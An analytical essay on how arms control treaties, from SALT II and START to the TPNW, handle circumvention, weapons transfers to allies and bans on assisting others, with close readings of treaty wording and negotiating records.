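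Gromyko had good reason to ask, because the Soviet Union was giving up a clause that named components and blueprints and needed to know how much of that ban the new wording kept. Vance had equally good reason to refuse. Saying that the clause allowed transfers might lose him the agreement, and saying that it restricted them would alarm the allies whom Brown had just reassured.

Gromyko's reasons for settling for this are less certain. Huisken suggests that the United States had partly conceded another Soviet demand, a ban on deploying cruise missiles in Western Europe. Vance reportedly had instructions to insist only on the right to deploy missiles with conventional warheads there, which implied that nuclear-armed ones were negotiable. This account rests on press reports of secret instructions. The final treaty, however, contained no lasting ban on nuclear cruise missiles in Europe.

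Moscow did not win a longer limit later that year either. Vance met Gromyko again on 22 December and reported another Soviet concession in a telegram of the same title (Vance, 1978). Gromyko reaffirmed that only the protocol limited ground- and sea-launched cruise missiles, and that its obligations would end when it expired.

This history complicates the case for open-ended wording. The United States, which wanted to keep arming its allies, preferred a ban on circumvention "in any other manner" to a ban on transferring missiles and blueprints. The open-ended ban was broader on paper but weaker in these negotiations, because it let American officials decide for themselves, at least at first, whether a request from Britain or West Germany counted as circumvention. A ban on transfers would have forced them to refuse particular requests.

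### Three readings of one sentence

The two governments could plausibly read Article XII in at least three ways. Suppose the United States gave an ally 20 long-range missiles of a kind that the treaty limited by number.

On the narrowest reading, the gift is lawful as long as the ally really controls the missiles, because the treaty caps what "each Party" has and the United States would stay within its limit. The gift would circumvent the cap only if the missiles stayed American in practice, for instance if American officers chose their targets or the ally was only storing them.

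Paul Nitze, a former arms negotiator and a leading critic of SALT II, read the clause more broadly in January 1979. In a paper that the Heritage Foundation quotes, he wrote that it would appear to ban "the significant transfer to third countries of weapons limited by the agreements". He thought it was unclear how far the ban covered components and technology. On his reading, the 20 missiles are probably illegal, because the Soviet Union would face more of the weapons it had bargained to limit, whoever owned them.

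Under the widest reading, which Nitze attributed to the Soviet government, the clause reportedly also banned the transfer of components, blueprints and directly relevant technology. That reading would have restored most of the Soviet Article XIV of 1975, and Gromyko would have given up almost nothing in April 1978.

Nitze's account is imperfect evidence. His knowledge of the Soviet position was second-hand, and he was writing for the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned against the treaty. He also described the ban as covering action that would circumvent "the purposes of the agreements", but the signed text refers to the treaty's "provisions". The purpose of SALT II was to reduce the danger of nuclear war, and almost any new weapon could be said to work against that. It is much harder to argue that a factory in Germany circumvents a provision capping American launchers at 2,250.

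The negotiating record also favours a narrower reading than the Soviet one. The Soviet Union proposed an explicit ban on blueprints and then withdrew it, so it could not easily claim that the treaty contained the ban anyway. Soviet lawyers could reply that Gromyko had withdrawn the proposal in return for the general clause and had told Vance that the clause's meaning still needed to be agreed. The dispute would then depend on a private conversation in which one side had declined to explain its own wording.

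The protocol provides a clearer case. Its Article IV, reprinted by the Federation of American Scientists (1979), made it "an integral part of the Treaty", so Article XII protected its limits too. Had the treaty been in force in 1980, the United States could not have deployed a long-range cruise missile on land. Giving such missiles to West Germany to deploy instead would have been using another state to do what the United States could not do itself, which even a reader sympathetic to Washington would find hard to defend. But the protocol did not ban development or tests, so sharing the technology for later use would not have circumvented its limits, and Brown's assurance about technology could still have held.

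The allies wanted something firmer than their own reading of the text. Hansard (1979), the record of British parliamentary debates, shows that on 25 October Lord Mottistone asked whether the government was satisfied with American assurances about circumvention under Article XII. Lord Trefgarne replied for the government that British interests were "safeguarded". Neither described the assurances. The British government had therefore received assurances that satisfied it, whereas Gromyko had asked for an agreed interpretation and received none.

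Such an assurance binds the government that gives it more than the other party to the treaty. If a Soviet official objected to a sale, the United States could not answer by citing what it had told Britain, unless the Soviet Union had accepted the same interpretation. American negotiators of the next treaty, START, dealt with this by writing an exemption for alliance cooperation into the text.

### American missiles in Europe

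From late 1983 the United States stationed ground-launched cruise missiles and Pershing II ballistic missiles in Western Europe. If SALT II had been in force, these missiles would have been the hardest test of Article XII. The United States kept control of them, so even the Soviet Article XIV of 1975 would not have covered them, because it dealt with transfers. A complaint would have had to rest on the general clause.

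Such a complaint would begin with the treaty's definition of an intercontinental missile. Article II set the minimum range at 5,500 kilometres because that is the shortest distance between the continental United States and the north-western Soviet border. A missile in West Germany needs far less range to strike the Soviet Union. By moving launchers closer, the United States could, through other states, add weapons that threatened Soviet territory without raising its count under the treaty.

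The Soviet claim that American missiles in Germany circumvented SALT II's limits is hard to dispute as a description of their military effect, but weaker as a reading of the treaty. Both sides had set the 5,500-kilometre threshold knowing that it would exclude shorter-range missiles, and it excluded the Soviet SS-20 as well. The United States could hardly accept that its missiles circumvented the limits while Soviet missiles aimed at Germany did not, though Moscow could reply that the SS-20 did not threaten American territory.

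The protocol gave the United States a better argument about cruise missiles. If Article XII had already banned them from Europe until 1985, the two governments would have had no reason to negotiate a separate ban that ended in 1981. Gromyko had also confirmed in December 1978 that nothing would limit ground-launched cruise missiles after that ban ended. This argument does not apply to the Pershing II, because the protocol's cruise missile limits did not cover it. For that missile, the Americans could point out that Semenov had asked in 1975 for a promise about nuclear systems within reach of Soviet territory and had not obtained it.

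The United States had the stronger position on the text and the record, but the case shows why some people support general wording. Under a list like Article IX of the ABM Treaty, the Soviet Union would have needed a ban on deploying these particular missiles abroad. It could at least have argued under Article XII that moving launchers closer defeated a limit based on distance, and the United States would have had to explain why that was wrong.

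### A treaty that never entered into force

Article XII never became binding treaty law. On 3 January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay its consideration of SALT II, and the treaty remained unratified. According to the Federation of American Scientists, international law still required each signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it made clear that it did not intend to join. Carter also announced in 1980 that the United States would comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement.

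The duty to protect a treaty's object and purpose is harder to breach than a ban on circumventing its provisions, so a Soviet complaint about the missiles in Europe would have been much weaker under the duty. The Soviet government would have had to show that the deployment made the whole agreement pointless, even though both sides were still broadly keeping to its ceilings. An American lawyer could also have argued that the duty had already lapsed, if Washington had by then made clear that it would not ratify. Even if the Senate had approved everything in 1979, the protocol would have expired two years before the first missiles arrived.

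The political commitments gave Moscow a somewhat stronger basis for objecting. In May 1982 President Ronald Reagan promised not to "undercut" the SALT agreements if Moscow showed equal restraint. In the ordinary sense of the word, stationing new missiles near Soviet territory might well undercut a limit on long-range missiles. But the word came from a presidential statement, not the treaty, and each government could judge for itself whether the other had kept its side. Reagan did so in 1984 and 1985, when he declared that the Soviet Union had violated its commitment.

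On 26 May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer base decisions about its strategic forces on SALT standards. Had SALT II been ratified, Article XIX would have required him to give six months' notice and explain which extraordinary events had jeopardised the country's supreme interests. Because it was not, he was ending only a political commitment. Even if ratified, the treaty would have expired on 31 December 1985.

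## START I, New START and the case for exempting existing alliances

Article XII of SALT II let the United States go on supplying its allies, but only by leaving Moscow unsure what the clause allowed. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in Moscow on 31 July 1991, banned the transfer of long-range nuclear weapons to other states but explicitly exempted existing alliance arrangements.

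### The Soviet submarine claim of 1972

The dispute over allied forces was almost twenty years old by then. The Interim Agreement of May 1972, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed together with the ABM Treaty, capped each side's submarine-launched missiles. The United States could increase its launchers from 656 to 710, and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950, if they dismantled older launchers. Britain and France also had missile submarines, but neither was a party to the agreement.

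According to Aerospace Corporation (2021), the Soviet Union declared that if America's NATO allies increased the number of their modern submarines, it would have the right to a corresponding increase in its own. The United States replied that it did not accept this claim.

Moscow had a real concern, since a missile from a British submarine would do as much damage to a Soviet city as one from an American submarine. But the Soviet claim would have let British or French shipbuilding decisions change a limit agreed between Washington and Moscow, and Washington could not tell either ally what to build. The claim also had little legal force, because one party cannot create a treaty right by announcing it. The Interim Agreement did not ban transfers, so the United States remained free to sell Britain as many missiles as Britain wanted.

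### Why an exemption might be better than silence

The United States had sold Britain missiles for its submarines since the 1960s, and no American government was likely to sign a treaty that ended the arrangement. Supporters of an exemption therefore argue that if the Soviet Union had insisted on a transfer ban without exceptions, it would probably have got no ban, or no treaty. A ban with one exception at least stopped the United States from supplying other allies.

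An open exception is also arguably more honest than a vague clause. In 1978 Vance refused to tell Gromyko what the SALT II clause allowed. In 1991 Soviet negotiators knew that Britain would receive American missiles, so they could decide whether the limits were still acceptable. If the clause had been vague, Moscow might have called the transfer cheating.

A hidden exception also weakens the rule for everyone. Suppose a treaty bans all transfers, and the United States keeps supplying Britain by claiming that a long-term sale with American maintenance is not a "transfer". The Soviet Union could then use the same definition to arm one of its allies. If the treaty names the arrangement as an exception, "transfer" can keep its ordinary meaning.

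The main objection is that an exemption for existing arrangements favours whichever state already has them. In 1991 that was only the United States.

### The START I wording

START I divided its rules on transfers between two texts. In Article XVI, the parties promised not to take on international obligations that would conflict with the treaty and agreed to consult about ambiguities. In the First Agreed Statement, one of 38 legally binding interpretations in an annex, they agreed not to transfer to "third States" any long-range weapons that the treaty limited. The Federation of American Scientists reprints both Article XVI and the *Annex Agreed Statements*.

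START I and New START both exempt "any patterns of cooperation, including obligations, in the area of strategic offensive arms" that existed at signature between a party and a third state. The exemption had to cover both the ban on transfers and the ban on conflicting obligations. If it had covered only transfers, Moscow could have argued that a new US sales contract with Britain was a conflicting obligation under Article XVI of START I.

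The transfer ban applies to the weapons that START I limited, mainly long-range missiles, their launchers and heavy bombers. Unlike the ban in the ABM Treaty, it does not mention blueprints. The exemption is wider than the ban because it covers cooperation "in the area of" such weapons, which includes training, maintenance and help with tests as well as deliveries.

But the exemption did not apply to the rest of the treaty. Article V banned each side from basing its long-range weapons outside its national territory, apart from port visits by submarines and temporary stays by bombers. The United States could therefore sell missiles to Britain but could not base its own long-range missiles there.

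### Trident missiles for Britain

The United States wanted to protect its sale to Britain of Trident II (D-5), a submarine-launched ballistic missile. The official American commentary on the treaty, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*, explains how the two sides settled what the exemption covered. In a formal statement of 9 December 1989, the United States told the Soviet Union that it would sell Britain the missile under a long-standing agreement, store and prepare the undeployed British missiles at King's Bay in Georgia, and let Britain use American test facilities.

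Such close cooperation made it harder to tell British missiles from American ones. START I assigned each type of missile a number of warheads and banned tests with more. Britain had no such limit, and American negotiators insisted that it could test Trident with any number it chose. The United States might then have tested its own missile with extra warheads and called the test British. On 11 July 1990 the chief American negotiator ruled this out by stating that any such missile launched from American soil would count as American. Launches from British submarines remained a matter for Britain. His Soviet counterpart said the Soviet Union was satisfied with these assurances.

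This answer left one way the United States might gain. American stations could track a British test with more warheads than the treaty allowed in an American test, and American engineers might learn something from the results. The official analysis notes that START did not regulate such tracking support, and it says that British testing "in no way constitutes circumvention". That is reasonable as long as Britain chose the tests for its own purposes, but a test that Britain ran at American request would be harder to defend.

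The treaty also required notice of missile transfers under the exemption, so the Soviet Union could account for missiles that left the American stock. These rules suggest that an exemption is easier to accept when the other side can see how the exempt partners use it.

### How far the British exemption extended

The two sides disagreed about how much American help to Britain the exemption should allow. Soviet negotiators tried to limit this help to the D-5 and, when that failed, to submarine-launched missiles in general. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty*, the United States refused both limits and described the arrangement as helping Britain maintain an independent nuclear force, whatever weapons that required.

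The difference remains in the statements that the two delegations exchanged in Geneva on 29 July 1991, reprinted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Statements* (1991). The American statement says the pattern of cooperation "currently includes" the agreement to sell Trident II. The Soviet statement, which purports to repeat the American one, says the pattern "currently consists of" providing Trident II missiles. Only the American wording leaves room for other weapons. The final treaty documents ran to over 600 pages, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva* (1991), yet the negotiators left this difference in place.

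The United States did make one concession, endorsing a statement by the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, that the British force would remain "a minimum one in no way comparable" to the Soviet and American forces. The statement gave Moscow a public standard to cite if the British force grew, though it set no number and did not bind Britain under the treaty.

The Soviet Union also warned in its statement that it would consider itself entitled to withdraw if the United States altered the arrangement in a way that circumvented the treaty's "terms and purposes" and changed the strategic balance. Article XVII already allowed withdrawal on six months' notice, on the same grounds as in SALT II. The warning therefore added no new right, but it let Washington know in advance what might provoke a withdrawal.

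In a separate statement dated 31 July, the Soviet Union confirmed that it had no comparable arrangement with anyone. The statement missed the final session through an oversight, and the Soviet Foreign Ministry handed it over in September. American officials concluded that Article XVI prohibited the Soviet Union from starting such an arrangement. The exemption thus preserved an American advantage for as long as the treaty lasted, and Moscow knowingly accepted this.

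### START II and New START

The next treaty, START II, included a transfer ban with no exemption. The United States and Russia signed it on 3 January 1993, and it would have eliminated heavy intercontinental missiles, the largest land-based kind. In Article II, each side promised not to transfer these missiles "to any recipient whatsoever, including any other Party to the START Treaty", according to NTI's *START II Treaty*.

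The last words closed a gap that the Soviet collapse had opened. START I banned transfers to "third States", but Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had since agreed to join it, and as parties they would not count as third states. The new wording prohibited Russia from sending heavy missiles to Kazakhstan, where some already stood. The parties agreed to apply this ban provisionally from the day of signature, which mattered because START II never entered into force.

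Both governments could easily accept an absolute ban here because neither was supplying an ally with heavy missiles and both had agreed to give them up. START II did not change the British arrangement. Its Article V kept the START I rules in force except where START II changed them.

New START, signed in Prague on 8 April 2010, also bans conflicting obligations and transfers, requires the parties to consult, and exempts existing alliances, all in Article XIII (text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). Two changes in wording could matter.

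New START bans transfers to "third parties", while START I banned transfers to "third States". The newer wording could cover a private company or an armed group, which START I did not clearly cover. The exemption still applies only to cooperation with "a third State", so a party could not use it to defend sales to a private firm acting on its own behalf.

Second, New START exempts arrangements that existed when it was signed, so the cut-off date moved from 1991 to 2010. START I had expired in December 2009, about four months before the signing, and New START's transfer ban took effect only in February 2011. An arrangement that either government began between December 2009 and the signing would have escaped START I's ban and been exempt from New START's. Neither government seems to have used this gap, but drafters who renew an exemption could avoid one by keeping the original date or naming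 the exempt arrangement.

The exemption in New START begins "This provision shall not apply", directly after the sentence on consultations, so one could argue that it lifts only the duty to consult. That reading would make the exemption nearly useless, and both governments plainly meant to continue the one in START I. The ambiguity does not arise in START I, which names the two provisions from which it exempts existing patterns of cooperation.

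### Three transfers that test the wording

Suppose Trident II wears out and the United States sells Britain its successor. The Soviet phrase "consists of" would exclude the new missile. The American reading would include it and has better support, because Trident replaced Polaris, the missile Britain bought in the 1960s. The existing pattern in 1991 therefore already included replacing one missile with another. A sale that gave Britain several times as many missiles would be harder to defend, though the exemption doesn't limit the number.

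Both START I and New START prohibit the United States from supplying Trident to an ally that has never had it. There is little doubt about this, because Washington declared in 1991 that Britain was the only ally it supplied with such weapons. The treaties' wording is weaker if the new ally gets the missiles from Britain, which is not a party and so can break neither treaty. If Washington agreed to the resale, Russia could argue that the United States had made the transfer itself through Britain, but Russia would have no general ban on circumvention to cite.

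The hardest case is a new type of weapon for an existing ally, such as long-range bombers for Britain. The words "in the area of strategic offensive arms" are broad enough to cover bombers, and the United States had refused in the START I talks to limit the arrangement to submarine missiles. But Russia could argue that "patterns" means what the two countries were doing at signature, which was selling missiles for submarines, not bombers. The negotiating record favours the United States, but the wording alone is ambiguous.

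The ban on transfers covers only arms "subject to" the treaty, so the first question about an entirely new kind of weapon is whether the treaty covers it. The American analysis of START I gives the example of boost-glide vehicles, which ride a rocket and then glide through the atmosphere to their target, and which might or might not count as a new kind of strategic arm. Under START I's Second Agreed Statement and New START's Article V, a party could raise the question in a joint commission, but neither text banned the weapon in the meantime. If the parties disagreed, the United States could claim the right to supply the weapon to Britain or to a new ally without any exemption.

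These cases suggest that the phrase "existing patterns" identifies the partner well but the weapons poorly. An exemption could name the partner, the permitted types of weapon and a maximum number. The United States would have resisted such detail in 1991, since it had already rejected a limit to one missile.

### The Pershing Ia missiles

In 1987 a similar dispute had nearly blocked the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. West Germany owned 72 Pershing Ia missiles in this range. Under NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangements, German units operated them while the United States controlled the warheads.

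The Soviet Union demanded that the treaty cover these missiles. It could argue that they were of little use without their warheads, which were American. The United States replied that the missiles belonged to an ally, and that a treaty between two governments could not limit a third country's weapons or its existing cooperation with Washington. Both arguments were partly right, because the ally owned the missiles and the United States owned the warheads. A treaty that covers only "American missiles" can be evaded if allies own the missiles and borrow the warheads.

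West Germany settled the matter itself when Chancellor Helmut Kohl announced on 26 August 1987 that it would dismantle the missiles, without replacing them, once the United States and the Soviet Union had carried out their own agreement. The INF Treaty, signed that December, did not name the German missiles, but it covered their American re-entry vehicles, the parts that carry the warheads to the target, through rules for those released from existing programmes of cooperation.

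The treaty did not ban transfers to allies. Its Article XIV only barred the parties from taking on conflicting obligations. Moscow therefore got what it wanted on these missiles, but no general rule for later cases. Kohl's promise was also more useful to Moscow than Hurd's in 1991, because Kohl promised to remove a weapon and Hurd promised only to keep a force small.

### British and French forces and the end of New START

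The exemption became more important as the superpowers' limits fell. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, by its own counting rules. In 2021 Britain raised the ceiling on its nuclear stockpile to 260 warheads, and the Kremlin objected. That is about 17 per cent of the New START limit, but only about 7 per cent of the 3,500 warheads that START II would have allowed. The comparison is rough, because the British ceiling includes warheads in storage.

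France builds its own missiles, so even a transfer ban with no exemption would not affect its force. Russia's complaint about France is therefore about the balance of power, not evasion. Only a treaty that included France, or a claim to extra weapons like the one the Soviet Union made, would address it. Russia's complaint about Britain is partly about transfers, because Britain's missiles are American. But Russia already knew about those missiles when it accepted the exemption in 2010.

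Russia announced on 21 February 2023 that it was suspending New START, two years after the parties had extended it to 5 February 2026 (Arms Control Association, *New START at a Glance*). President Vladimir Putin told parliament that before discussing the treaty again, Russia had to know how to take account of the British and French arsenals. He also cited Western help for Ukrainian attacks on Russian bomber bases as a reason. The treaty let a dissatisfied party raise an ambiguity in the commission or withdraw on three months' notice, but it did not mention suspension.

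In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year after it expired if the United States did the same. He did not make the offer conditional on British or French limits, which suggests that Moscow could accept the exemption for a while. But Russian officials have continued to argue that a future agreement must take both arsenals into account. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and its transfer ban and the exemption lapsed with it.

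## The case for banning all help to anyone

START I let the United States keep supplying Britain with Trident missiles. The strictest drafters would outlaw that kind of help. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), adopted in 2017, has each party promise never to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty forbids its parties to do. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor (2026), a yearly compliance review by a disarmament watchdog, counts American work on Britain's Trident missiles as assistance of this kind. Neither country has joined the treaty, so neither is breaking it, but a party giving the same help would have to stop.

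### Why ban help as well as transfers

A state that wants a weapon needs engineers, money, materials and somewhere to test, and a non-transfer clause leaves most of that help lawful. If A, in the earlier example, had joined a treaty that banned launchers altogether, an assistance ban would have covered the engineers, the loan and the test range it gave C. The drafters would not have had to guess which kinds of help A would give. An assistance ban in the Treaty of Versailles would have covered the German constructors who supervised submarine building in Japan.

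The word "anyone" extends the ban to help for non-parties, companies, armed groups and individuals. The ban covers help with any activity the treaty forbids to its parties, so a party may not help C build launchers even though C is free to build them.

An assistance ban can also be easier to apply than Article XII of SALT II, which left the two sides to argue about what counted as circumvention. The ban usually appears in the same article as the activities it covers, and the complaint is that a party helped with one of them.

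Some drafters also support the ban for moral reasons. Cluster munitions scatter small bomblets over a wide area, and the ones that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. *Interoperability and the Prohibition on Assistance* (Corsi and Rogers, 2008), written at Harvard Law School for the negotiators of a treaty against these weapons, argued that without an assistance ban a party could help an ally use them and so contribute to the deaths that the treaty was meant to prevent. Corsi and Rogers also expected the clause to discourage non-parties from using the weapons, because their partners could no longer help plan attacks with them or store or transport them. They cited American military lawyers' warnings that the similar clause in the treaty against landmines might affect partners' ability to refuel aircraft, move supplies or plan missions. This shows that the clause could inconvenience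 a non-party, but not that it would make the non-party give up the weapon.

Britain proposed deleting the clause from the cluster munitions treaty because several governments feared that it would expose their soldiers to prosecution when they fought beside Americans. Corsi and Rogers conceded that, even without the clause, one could argue that the treaty's humanitarian purpose implied a ban on assistance. But treaty interpretation starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, and they thought that nobody was likely to read in a ban that the negotiators had removed.

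The main drawback of such a strict promise is that the states with the most help to give may not agree to it. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor counted 38 non-parties whose conduct in 2025 would have breached the TPNW's clause. They included the United States, Russia, Britain and France, and all 33 states that the Monitor regards as relying on an ally's nuclear weapons.

### The wording from 1963 to 2017

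The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, already had a clause against helping others to test. Drafters of later treaties changed the clause's verbs and the people and activities it covered.

| Treaty | The promise | Help to whom | Help with what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | To refrain from "causing, encouraging, or in any way participating in" | No limit stated | Nuclear explosions that the treaty bans |
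| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Not to "assist, encourage, or induce", by any means | States, alone or in groups, and international organisations | Making or acquiring the weapons |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Not to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way" | Anyone | Anything forbidden to a party |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | The same | Anyone | Anything forbidden to a party |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | Not to "assist, encourage or induce" | Anyone | Anything forbidden to a party |
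| TPNW, 2017 | Not to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way" | Anyone | Anything forbidden to a party |

The verb "participating" in the 1963 treaty fits a state that joins in someone else's test, but it is less clear that a state participates in a test by lending money for it. "Assist" covers the loan more easily. It first appeared in the series in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which uses all three verbs for a narrower ban on helping states without nuclear weapons to get them.

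The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its parties to transfer the weapons to "any recipient whatsoever", but its ban on assistance mentions only states, groups of states and international organisations. A government that trained a private group to grow anthrax could argue that it had transferred nothing and assisted no state.

The Chemical Weapons Convention closed that gap with the word "anyone". It also extended the ban on help from making and acquiring weapons to every activity the treaty forbids, including use. Corsi and Rogers found the clause in drafts from 1986 onwards and no record of a dispute about it. The negotiators of the Mine Ban Treaty did argue about their clause, because several of their states expected to fight beside states that still laid mines. The clause entered the second draft in March 1997, and the final text kept it unchanged.

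The first draft of the cluster munitions treaty, from May 2007, contained the words "in any way". The draft of that December dropped them, and a diplomatic conference in Dublin adopted the *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) without them. A government could cite the deletion as a sign that some kinds of help are lawful. But the remaining text has no such limit, since each party promises "never under any circumstances" to assist anyone.

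The TPNW restored "in any way" and added a separate ban on seeking or receiving help with a forbidden activity. Article IX of the ABM Treaty did not ban seeking or receiving help, so the United States could buy sensors from a German laboratory. The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1996, however, used the verbs of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty instead of the newer wording.

### What each verb means

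None of these treaties defines the three verbs. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor offers the fullest definitions for the TPNW. Its definitions do not bind the treaty's parties. The group strongly supports the treaty, but its definitions still put real limits on what the verbs cover.

On this account, assisting means contributing significantly to a forbidden activity while knowing that the contribution will help it "in the ordinary course of events". The help need not be essential. It can be money, equipment, expert advice, seconded scientists or military support, and a state can also assist by failing to act. The forbidden activity has to be under way or close in time, not merely a theoretical possibility.

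The early-warning radar at Thule, which caused trouble under the ABM Treaty, illustrates that last condition. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor (2024) considered what would happen if Denmark joined the TPNW. Denmark would break the treaty if the United States used the radar to pick imminent targets for nuclear weapons, but not if the data only warned a population of an attack. The report concluded that hosting the radar does not count as assisting nuclear use today, because nuclear targeting remains hypothetical, but still recommended that Denmark give assurances.

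To encourage is to persuade someone to carry out a forbidden activity, or to try to, whether or not they do it. A government can encourage by endorsing a policy document, and the encouragement lasts until the government clearly withdraws it. On this basis, the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor finds that all 33 states that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons encourage forbidden activities, since each has endorsed statements in favour of nuclear deterrence. A NATO member could join the TPNW and stay in the alliance, but it would have to reject such language, for instance in a footnote.

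To induce is to offer something in exchange for the forbidden activity, such as offering aid to a government if it agrees to produce plutonium for weapons. Every inducement is also an encouragement, so the third verb seems to emphasize the ban more than widen it.

### The general rule in Article 16

International law already has a rule on helping others to break the law. Under Article 16 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state that assists another state in a wrongful act is responsible if it knew the circumstances and if the act would also have been wrongful if it had committed the act itself.

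Suppose a party to the cluster munitions treaty flies a non-party ally's cluster bombs to an airfield, and the ally drops them. Article 16 applies only if the ally's act is wrongful. The ally never accepted the ban, so the treaty does not make its use of the bombs wrongful, although a particular attack might break the general laws of war. The treaty's ban on assistance has no such requirement. The party breaches it by helping the ally do something the treaty forbids the party to do.

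Article 16 therefore does little against evasion through non-parties, the kind that most worries arms control drafters. It also applies only to help given to states, while an assistance ban covers help to a company or a militia too.

Article 16's other conditions have influenced how lawyers read assistance bans. The treaty clauses do not mention knowledge, but the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor interprets them as requiring it. The Monitor also says the help must contribute significantly to the banned act but need not be essential to it, which matches the Commission's commentary on Article 16. The commentary goes further and requires that the helper intended to make the wrongful act easier. Adding that condition to an assistance ban would excuse a government that knew what its ally would do with the help but gave it for another reason.

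### Broad and narrow readings

In 2010 Human Rights Watch set out the broad reading of the assistance clause in the cluster munitions treaty, defining assistance as any act or omission that "proximately contributes" to a forbidden activity. Under this definition, a party may not plan an attack with cluster bombs, let them cross its territory or airspace, store them for an ally, or invest in the companies that make them.

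The narrow reading requires a link between the help and a specific forbidden act. Corsi and Rogers took it from Stuart Maslen's legal commentary on the Mine Ban Treaty. In Maslen's view, a party may give logistical support to a state that generally uses mines if the support is not for a specific operation involving them. Medical treatment for a soldier hurt while laying mines is also lawful. Sweden stated that joining a military operation with a non-party was not in itself encouragement.

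Both camps accept that the Mine Ban Treaty forbids planning the use of mines, training others to lay them, and guarding or transporting them. Britain, which wanted the clause out of the cluster munitions treaty, listed all of these as unacceptable under the Mine Ban Treaty. The camps disagree about help that is more passive or more remote, and Article 21 of the cluster munitions treaty, on joint operations with non-parties, complicates that disagreement in wartime.

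Most governments that have spoken about transit take the broad view. Austria and Germany banned it by law, and Human Rights Watch listed twelve other states that considered it forbidden. The group knew of only one state, the Netherlands, that had publicly argued the opposite. The broad view seems sound even under Maslen's test if the host knows that a particular flight is carrying cluster bombs to an attack. It is harder to apply to an ally's routine flights, because the host may never learn what they carry.

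Foreign stockpiles divided governments more evenly. Bulgaria, Madagascar, Malta and Mexico, none of which hosted any, said that the treaty forbade them. Britain hosted American cluster munitions and denied any legal duty to remove them, but promised to seek their removal within eight years in keeping with the spirit of the treaty. Article 3 requires a party to destroy weapons under its "jurisdiction and control", and an American depot in England is arguably under British jurisdiction but American control. The draft had "jurisdiction or control", and Human Rights Watch attributed the change to a clerical error. But Article 4, on clearing unexploded bomblets, uses "or", so a lawyer could argue that the difference was deliberate. If it was, only the assistance ban would require Britain to act.

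The timing of the two arguments might make a cautious government uneasy. Before the treaty's adoption, Corsi and Rogers reassured governments, in a memorandum supervised by a Human Rights Watch researcher, that the clause required a link to a specific act. Two years after the adoption, Human Rights Watch asked governments to apply the clause to passive help and investment. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, since Human Rights Watch also accepted that merely taking part in a joint operation was lawful. But a government that had relied on the first account would have promised more than it expected. Negotiators can avoid this by defining "assist" in the treaty instead of leaving its meaning to national declarations that may differ.

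### Investment in the makers of banned weapons

Several governments have written the broad reading into their financial law. Belgium was the first, in 2007, when it banned banks and other financial institutions from investing in makers of cluster munitions. It did this by choice, before the treaty existed, and not to carry out an assistance ban. After the treaty was adopted, Luxembourg and New Zealand made such investment a crime for public and private investors. Ireland banned only the investment of public money. France said its ban on assistance covered both direct and indirect financing, while Britain's law covered only direct financing.

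These laws, which Human Rights Watch collected in 2010, give the same clause quite different effects. A pension fund that buys shares in a company with a small cluster bomb division could be breaking the law in New Zealand but not in Britain. The argument for covering the fund is that a factory needs capital. The objection is that buying existing shares on a stock exchange pays the previous owner, not the factory, so the fund's link to any bomb is weak.

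In the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's reading of the TPNW, whether financing is lawful depends on the investor's influence and the purpose of the money. Ordinary share purchases are lawful, but significant or controlling stakes and loans earmarked for nuclear weapons work are not. Cuba took a stricter position when it joined, declaring that the treaty forbids financing any banned activity.

The word "significant" is hard to apply here too. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor says that no fixed percentage can define it. It lists Spain, which owns about 4 per cent of Airbus, among the states whose stakes it considers incompatible with the treaty. An Airbus subsidiary owns 37.5 per cent of MBDA, the maker of France's nuclear cruise missiles, so Spain's indirect share of MBDA is about 1.5 per cent. A private fund with a stake of the same size could reasonably wonder whether it was also in breach.

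The clause's effect on the nuclear industry is uncertain. The campaign groups Pax and ICAN counted 260 financial institutions with significant ties to 24 nuclear weapons producers between January 2022 and August 2024, down from 287 in the previous count. The companies work for nuclear-armed states outside the treaty, and investors may have had other reasons to sell. But in December 2025 the European Commission approved rules that let investments in such companies meet sustainable finance standards.

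### Russian missile tests in Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan ratified the TPNW in 2019 and still leases Russia the Sary-Shagan range, where the Soviet Union once tested its ABM interceptors. According to The Diplomat's *Kazakhstan and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2019), critics argued from the start that Kazakhstan relied on Russian nuclear weapons through a military alliance and let Russia test missile defences on its soil. Both charges were fairly weak, because the alliance has never adopted an official document that gives it a nuclear role, and missile defences are not nuclear weapons.

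A stronger case arose on 11 April 2023, when Russia fired an intercontinental missile with a training warhead at a mock target at Sary-Shagan. This appears to have been the first such test there since the treaty took effect in 2021, according to the Arms Control Association's *An Early Test for the TPNW*. The next day, the watchdog argued in *Is Kazakhstan assisting Russia’s nuclear-weapons programme?* (2023) that developing nuclear weapons includes testing the missiles meant to carry them, so a party that allows such a test assists with development.

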